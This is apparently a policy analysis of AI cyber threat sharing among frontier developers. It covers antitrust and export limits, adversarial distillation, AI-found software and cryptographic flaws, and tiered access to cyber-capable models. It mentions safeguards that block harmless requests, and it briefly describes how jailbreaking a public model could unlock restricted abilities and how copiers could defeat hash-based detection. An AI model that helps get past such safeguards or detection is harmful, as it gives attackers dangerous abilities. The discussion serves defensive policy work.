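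A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but companies would lose a clear defence and have to rely on general law. Daniel told Roll Call that established sharing had not changed much during the uncertainty, but that new organisations may have held back from starting. That is a reason to worry more about AI developers than banks, since the developers' exchange is less than two years old.

Privacy law outside the United States adds conditions. Under European law, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but companies may process only what they need for that purpose. Company A could more easily justify sending the group's payment details than a complete record of its conversations.

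Export controls could also limit what developers share. The US government restricts the transfer of some technology abroad, and it can treat disclosure to a foreign national inside the country as an export. In 2026 it placed controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. A developer might need a licence to send Google DeepMind's researchers in London a detailed account of how a controlled model carries out an attack. Meserole has asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export law, and also wants to know when the public could demand to see what companies voluntarily tell the government.

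### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of AI, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. The complaint relies mainly on public statements from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

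The reported claims do not concern threat sharing. A promise to release models later may leave customers with a worse product, but a warning about a criminal group does not harm them. The suit could still make sharing harder. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers may ask for records of contacts between the companies, and a cautious legal department might then allow fewer contacts of any kind. The suit also illustrates Just Security's point that even favorable guidance from the Justice Department would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

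Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman replying that the work does not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Altman is probably right about ordinary threat sharing, because the six companies have done it since 2025, but coordinated delays are much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

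A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect both threat sharing and coordinated delays. It covers six kinds of risk: theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious risks to critical infrastructure; loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI; AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers; and certain weaknesses that let intruders in. A company that relied on the law would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. These are sensible safeguards, but Congress doesn't have to put sharing and delay in the same bill. Threat sharing has a precedent in CISA 2015 and poses little danger to customers,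 so Congress could protect it without settling the harder argument about delay.

### Copying models through their answers

Threat sharing is hardest to separate from commercial interest when the threat is adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. Developers also distil their own models, often to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that adversarial distillation often relies on covert access and breaks the teacher's terms of use. How much the student learns depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

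The danger is greatest when the copier releases the student as an open-weight model, because criminals then get the teacher's coding ability without its safeguards. Just Security cites testimony by Meserole that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation has helped cut that lead to between four and six months. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model when developing Kimi K3. But the shrinking lead does not show how much distillation contributed, because Chinese developers also do their own research and learn from published work. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models measured the gap but did not explain it.

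Copying is hard to detect because honest customers send similar requests. Suppose a copier collects a million answers a month through 1,000 accounts divided equally between three developers. Each developer sees about 333 accounts that send 1,000 requests each, which might look like ordinary business use. If the developers shared their data, they could notice that accounts at all three came from the same networks and sent the same questions. The think tank CNAS has suggested sharing network origins, account details, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to see whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. A copier can defeat this check by varying the prompts slightly, because changing a single word changes the hash.

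Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Meserole later testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The two accounts are compatible if the companies share some signs of copying but decide separately what to do about them. Just Security's claim that American companies "are not collaborating" to stop distillation is therefore more accurate about countermeasures than about detection.

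The companies have a clear commercial motive. According to Bloomberg, they fear that imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers, and US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China* notes that the legal and political route to stopping distillation remains unclear. One difficulty is that a shared list of suspected copiers could also be a list of competitors. If three companies that dominate a market all refuse to serve a cheaper competitor, customers may be worse off, even if every company on the list broke the terms of service.

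CISA 2015 fits distillation poorly for the same reason. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. That exclusion may not apply to the many copiers who use business accounts or false identities, but it shows that Congress did not want the Act to enforce companies' contracts. Daniel said that an updated Act should define distillation.

The danger can be real even if developers also have a commercial motive for raising it. An openly released model that can attack networks helps criminals, even if its release also costs OpenAI money. But the safety argument is much stronger against a company that endangers the public by distilling a model's cyber abilities and releasing the result without safeguards than against one that distils a writing assistant and sells it with good safeguards. The second company mainly hurts the original developer's profits.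 The Forum could reduce suspicion by sharing only information about dangerous abilities and applying the same test to American and Chinese companies that copy models.

### How to judge the exchange

The Forum has published no figures on how many warnings its members have sent, how long they took to arrive or what recipients did with them. Outsiders know that members have shared something and that the Forum considers the results promising, but they can't tell from this whether the exchange passed on two jailbreaks in a year or stopped fifty gangs.

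It would help if the Forum published four figures once a year, which it could do without naming a customer or revealing a jailbreak: the number of findings members sent, the median time from discovery to delivery, the share of findings that a recipient acted on, and the number of further malicious accounts that recipients found. The number of findings alone could mislead, because a member could send thousands of stale network addresses. Meserole's advice that channels favour useful signals over volume is sound, but to show that it follows this advice, the Forum would have to report how recipients used the signals.

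Speed matters most when a warning concerns an attack in progress. A ShinyHunters affiliate took over one company's cloud systems within hours, so a warning delayed a day by legal review would have come too late. A warning with the same delay could still have shortened the month that the French-speaking hacktivist spent with stolen keys. Attackers can keep using a jailbreak until developers fix it, so even a slow warning about one is worth sending. Developers could have their lawyers approve standard kinds of warning in advance, so that investigators need legal advice only on unusual ones.

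Because the agreement is voluntary, a member can also withhold what it knows. Reporting a jailbreak reveals a weakness in the company's own product, and a company can benefit from other members' reports without making any itself. Six companies that deal with each other regularly can notice if one never contributes, but this becomes harder as the group grows. Members may also trust a larger group less with their secrets.

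But the group does not include SpaceXAI, any startup or smaller company, or the Chinese makers of strong open-weight models. In the opening example, a gang that six developers had banned could move to a seventh developer's model, and if that model is open-weight, nobody can ban the gang from using it. Sharing among the six is most valuable while their models are clearly better than whatever the gang can get elsewhere.

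In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The May brief still described this as a plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, doesn't mention a new member or the start of a wider trial.

### Sector centres and newer proposals

Older industries share threats through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect warnings from companies in one sector, such as water or banking, and pass them to the rest of that sector. Their members are mostly possible victims. If one utility finds malware on its control system, the others can look for the same file. The Forum's members make the tool the attacker uses, so they can see prompts and jailbreaks that no utility would. In the earlier example, each group would see only part of the attack,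 so the water sector's ISAC could circulate the malware and the addresses while the Forum circulated the jailbreak.

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer comparison because its members include security companies that compete with each other. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' research before publication. Brown works for Trinity Cyber and was writing on the Alliance's site, so the article is partly promotion, and the number doesn't measure how many attacks the indicators stopped. Still, the example shows that competitors can share routinely and on a large scale. Indicators such as network addresses are easier to share than jailbreaks, though, because they usually don't reveal a weakness in the sender's product.

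The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that would combine intelligence from several organisations. A government centre could add secret intelligence about foreign groups and include developers that the Forum leaves out. It would also need staff, and Daniel told Roll Call that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also part of the department, has been sending out fewer alerts, and blamed lower staffing and funding.

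Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because trusted relationships take time to build. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the point about trust is fair. Under a confidentiality agreement, a company may tell five competitors things it would not tell an office that might inform a regulator. The government could keep the Forum's exchange and connect it to the ISACs, with a rule that developers promptly pass on any information a potential victim needs. It would still need a way to include the smaller developers.

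Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, also plans a channel for sharing threats, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The alliance has more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), so it could reach many companies that the Forum does not. With that many members, it will probably have to be more careful than the Forum about circulating jailbreaks that still work.

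Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its stated purpose is to set standards, but it could speed up sharing by agreeing on a common format for warnings. Without one, a developer that belongs to several groups may have to describe the same gang in several formats while the gang is still active.

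## Finding, disclosing and repairing flaws in bulk

Repairing a flaw stops every attacker who relied on it, whereas a warning about a gang is useful only until the gang changes its methods. AI models now find flaws much faster than people can repair them, so how much safer software becomes depends mostly on the people who check the models' reports and write and install patches.

### From a model's report to an installed patch

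Anthropic's scans of open-source software are a well-documented example of the process. A model first reports a possible flaw, which may be a crash it caused or only a suspicion about some code. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026), on a public dashboard of these findings, says this human review limits how fast the process can go. Some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported because nobody has had time.

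The severity rating depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw. A flaw that only crashes an image viewer is less urgent than one that lets an attacker impersonate a bank. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a programming mistake in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. The flaw was rated critical because a criminal could have used it to pass off a perfect copy of a bank's site as the real one.

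In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after there has been time for a repair. According to Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, finders by convention publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline gives slow vendors a reason to act. But if a volunteer maintainer has forty reports and can fix only ten of the flaws in 90 days, publishing the other thirty on time would mainly help attackers.

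The maintainer has to understand the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. This took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Installing the fix is the last step and the hardest to measure. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. A fix to wolfSSL has to reach the companies that build the library into their devices, and then the owners of those devices. Meanwhile, attackers can study the released fix to develop an exploit, as exploit_agent did without human help.

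### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public, saying that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it predicted that many other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards.

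Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* names 11 partners: the technology companies Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join from more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

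Most of the money came as credits for using Anthropic's models. Besides the offer of up to $100 million in model use, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August, it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for repairing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but only the $4 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, could pay volunteers to review them.

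By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners confirmed or repaired.

The published figures on confirmation and repair come from Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Some news reports have confused these figures with the partners' results. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, confirming 1,587 as real but agreeing with the rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

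Anthropic also changed the project's confidentiality terms that month. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners may now share what they find with other companies, governments and the public. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. The change matters for shared code because a bank outside the project may run the same library as a partner and need the same warning.

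The latest open-source figures cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the first figures in May.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
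| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over these months, maintainers received about 650 reports and released about 100 patches per month. The true number of patches may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

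### Programmes elsewhere

The US defence research agency DARPA promoted this work with its AI Cyber Challenge, the competition in which an agent found and patched the SQLite flaw in 2024. Competitors had to build systems that could both find and repair flaws. Google's Big Sleep found about 20 zero-days in the summer of 2025. OpenAI launched a security agent called Aardvark late that year, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft and Amazon have used their own agents to find and repair flaws. In May 2026 OpenAI announced Daybreak, which combines its Codex Security tool with GPT-5.5 to build protection into software as developers write it.

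Mozilla has had the most encouraging results. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla employs people who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update automatically. A volunteer project may have neither advantage, even if it uses the same model.

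Large vendors' customers will receive a growing number of updates. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time. This means more work for a utility that has to shut down equipment to install patches.

The companies' totals cannot be ranked because they are counts of different things. Mozilla's 271 are repairs, Google's 20 or so are confirmed flaws, and most of Anthropic's 37,966 are possible flaws that no outside firm has checked.

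### How a backlog grows

Consider a group of open-source projects that receives 500 confirmed flaws a month and can repair 120. The number of unrepaired flaws grows by 380 a month, so after six months it is

6 × (500 – 120) = 2,280.

Even if the models stopped finding new flaws once the backlog reached 2,280, the maintainers would need another 19 months to repair them all. If attackers independently found 1 per cent of the unrepaired flaws each month, they would have about 23 new ones to use in the first month after that point.

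A backlog is less dangerous if maintainers repair the worst flaws first, but they need accurate severity ratings to do so. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. At those rates, Claude would label 458 of the 500 flaws urgent, but maintainers would consider only about 257 serious. If maintainers picked 120 of the 458 at random to repair, about 67 would be serious. Accurate ratings could nearly double that number, to 120, for the same number of repairs.

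### When AI also writes the patch

Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use them for this. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Those companies were repairing their own code, so they did not have to persuade anyone outside the company to accept the changes.

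How much this helps depends on how much work is left for the maintainers. In the example, assume each repair takes ten hours: two to confirm the problem, five to write the patch, and three to review and test it. The maintainers have 1,200 hours a month. If a model writes the patches, each repair takes five hours of their time, so they can complete 240 a month, and the backlog after six months falls from 2,280 to 1,560. If reports also arrive with reliable proof, so confirmation takes no time, they can complete 400 a month and the backlog falls to 600. To keep up with all 500 new flaws each month, they could spend at most 2.4 hours on each.

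Skipping some of the review is tempting but risky, because a patch that removes a flaw can also break something users need, and the test suite may not cover that case. If 2 per cent of patches cause a failure, releasing 500 a month instead of 120 raises the number of monthly failures from about two to ten. Anthropic sensibly requires a person to approve every patch in Claude Security, but a reviewer with hundreds waiting may approve them too quickly.

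In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was a routine update to CrowdStrike's own security product rather than a patch for a vulnerability, but a hurried patch could fail in the same way. An operator can reduce the danger by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a tested way to undo it.

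### Disputes over the numbers

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is the harshest critic of Glasswing's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. Garrity also traced 442 CVEs, the public identification records for vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. They made up about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them.

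Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard counts all 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. KIberblick adds that neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Garrity also takes 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while reports sat waiting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they suggest poor sorting rather than delay.

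The low number of exploited flaws could mean either that the flaws were not useful to attackers or that maintainers repaired them in time. To tell which, Garrity would need to compare them with flaws of similar severity that people had found.

The criticism is stronger on accuracy. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent "true positives" covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, so it does not show how good the unreviewed reports are. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. A maintainer who receives ten reviewed reports may therefore have fewer than nine useful ones.

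Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found far more errors in a later batch of reports than in the five Mythos Preview findings that Epoch AI described. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided in early November. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings straight from the model to projects that ask for them. If that is right, the result shows how much work the outside firms had been doing and does not contradict the 94.2 per cent.

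Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) presented OSS Scanner as a way around the shortage of reviewers. Participation is voluntary, and according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service suits projects that can already keep up with serious reports. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic forces work on volunteers. But a maintainer who wants to know about dangerous flaws quickly may feel obliged to join, and would then have to sort out the false reports unpaid. Anthropic could reduce this work by sending only findings that come with a demonstration the maintainer can run.

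In a small trial, KIberblick checked every finding from its AI scanner and included reproducible evidence with each report. Maintainers repaired 80 per cent of 120 flaws in 15 projects. KIberblick was describing its own product, and these maintainers may have been unusually responsive, but the result supports checking findings carefully over reporting as many as possible.

In June, Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures without details. The details have to stay secret while a flaw remains open, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each full report in the ledger. When it publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a finding after the fact, but it doesn't prove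 that an unpublished finding is real. The ledger also covers only 7,349 findings and none of the partners' work.

Finally, some critics say that smaller models can find the same flaws, and the security company Aisle used such models to find the ones Anthropic had published as examples. A team that reproduces a published finding has an advantage, because it knows that the flaw exists and roughly where it is. But Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Maintainers therefore get more reports from more senders, and an attacker is more likely to find a flaw during the 90 days it is kept secret. A shorter deadline would reduce that risk only if maintainers could meet it.

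### Flaws that no single vendor can patch

The wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in one library's code, so its maintainers could repair it. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to deal with, because every correct implementation has it. Two computers also have to use the same method to communicate, so a bank can't drop the old one until its customers' browsers support a replacement.

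In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks on cryptographic methods that Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a post-quantum scheme, meaning one designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Large enough quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption in use today.

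HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise a hidden relationship between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. This reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long for the original level of security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

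The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impossible in practice because it requires the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, a number with 32 digits, and it does not affect full AES.

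Each result cost about $100,000 in model use. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model had produced in a week. Human review limits the pace of this work, as it does with software flaws, and fewer people are qualified to review cryptographic attacks.

Disclosure was fairly simple because nobody depended on either target. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack when it informed NIST's public mailing list. CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* quotes a cryptography executive who took the HAWK result as a sign that NIST's evaluation works. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model found a practical weakness in a system already in use.

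### The weaknesses disclosed in December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They did not name any algorithm, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

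The statement followed several days of confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods at once, and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible if the weaknesses would be hard to exploit now but could become easier, and officials should have explained that. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail encouraged rumours that banking would be vulnerable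 within days.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA has disputed the reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used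 cryptography.

The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, and spies cannot steal an attack from a company that has not developed it. The companies reply, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports this reply. A compromise is still possible, in which researchers show that a method is weak, and so warn people to replace it, without building the most efficient attack they can.

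Relying on the NSA also has a drawback, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, and so can gain from a weakness that stays unfixed. Its public call to replace the affected methods is reassuring in this case. However, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had told any other government, and British officials could confirm the discovery only in general terms. An agreed procedure should include allied governments, standards bodies and a few independent cryptographers who can check the claims confidentially.

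Organisations can start replacing old encryption methods before they know which ones are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA and elliptic curves are the main older methods for setting up secure connections and proving identity. Prince's advice is a cautious assumption and does not confirm that either method is weak. But both were already due for replacement because of quantum computers, so an organisation that follows his advice will lose little if the assumption is wrong.

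New encryption cannot protect data that an attacker has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital takes three years to change its encryption, the old encryption must hold for 23 years to protect the last records sent with it. Data that must stay secret for a long time should therefore move to the new encryption first. Systems that verify software updates are also urgent, because an attacker who could forge a vendor's signature could distribute malware as a patch.

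Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and their critical systems sooner. Few hospitals or utilities can move that fast, and most will have to wait for their suppliers. They may also have to replace the new algorithms later. Anthropic has published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though Johnson reports that these are not serious enough to stop their use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore puts more weight on crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An organisation buying equipment that will run for twenty years should ask for crypto-agility in the contract.

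## Deciding who gets the strongest cyber abilities

After finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the details. Developers similarly have to decide who gets access to any model that can find such weaknesses or break into a company's network, as well as for what work and how soon.

### The main choices

A developer can release the model to everyone and rely on safeguards to block attacks. Small companies then get its general coding ability on the first day, without having to apply. But anyone who finds a reliable way past the safeguards gets the dangerous abilities too, and safeguards strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some legitimate security work.

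Under trusted access, the developer relaxes safeguards for people who have proved who they are and explained what they do. An identity check gives the developer evidence about a user's intentions that the request alone does not. But checks take time, and a person with a clean record can still lie.

A closed list of partners, as in Project Glasswing, is easier to supervise. If the developer picks the makers of widely used software, those companies' fixes also protect millions of other people. But fifty partners will spend most of their effort on their own products.

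Keeping the model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but defenders can't use it either, and spies can still try to steal it. The delay is most useful if the developer uses it to build better safeguards.

A developer can also make a model worse at hacking by removing material about attacks from its training data. Unlike account monitoring or identity checks, this still has some effect after people have downloaded an open-weight model. But it may also make the model worse at defensive work that needs the same knowledge.

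In August 2026 Anthropic also began offering defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. Customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. The service is meant only for code that the customer owns, because a detailed report on an unpatched flaw would still help an attacker.

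### One model, two products

Anthropic has used most of these methods on the same family of models. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it did not have good enough safeguards. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had reversed itself. Anthropic explained that it had built better safeguards in the meantime.

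Since then, Anthropic has sold one underlying model under two names. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cyber and biological work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations and researchers can use it. In June, Anthropic had Fable 5 pass questions on some risky subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes stopped harmless requests.

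The split lets ordinary customers use the strongest model for everything else and vetted defenders use the same model without waiting for a special version. The drawback is that Fable's safeguards now have to guard all of Mythos's abilities. In April, an outsider who wanted to use Mythos Preview had to steal the model or get into a partner's account, but now they can buy a Fable account and look for a jailbreak that gives them the same abilities.

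The page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attack scenarios. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that anyone can buy, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off, so only those safeguards kept the public from using a model that was better at these scenarios than Mythos 5.1.

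### Anthropic's three tiers

Defenders who need fewer restrictions apply to a programme that Anthropic expanded in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
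| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. They must also state that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Red Team applicants also need background checks and company-controlled devices, because anyone who took over one of their accounts would get a tool for writing exploits.

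Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work. For a testing firm, public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability is enough. A smaller firm with neither such credit nor a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. An in-house team must show that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

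Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, and on Mythos models it does so for 30 days by default. Its staff can review conversations that its systems flag. Some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without having their data kept. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models on clients' systems, and the clients may see the firm's finished reports but not the model's raw output.

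### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme is now part of its Daybreak security products, and OpenAI has divided it into two tiers:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individual adults, companies and governments | Organisations |
| Main work | Sorting and checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised security tests, controlled research on vulnerabilities |
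| Models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | Also newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red, and its users can connect only from network addresses they have registered. Approval loosens a model's safeguards only for some work. An administrator has to enable access for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app a user then turns it on for the work that needs it. The standard safeguards apply to everything else that person does.

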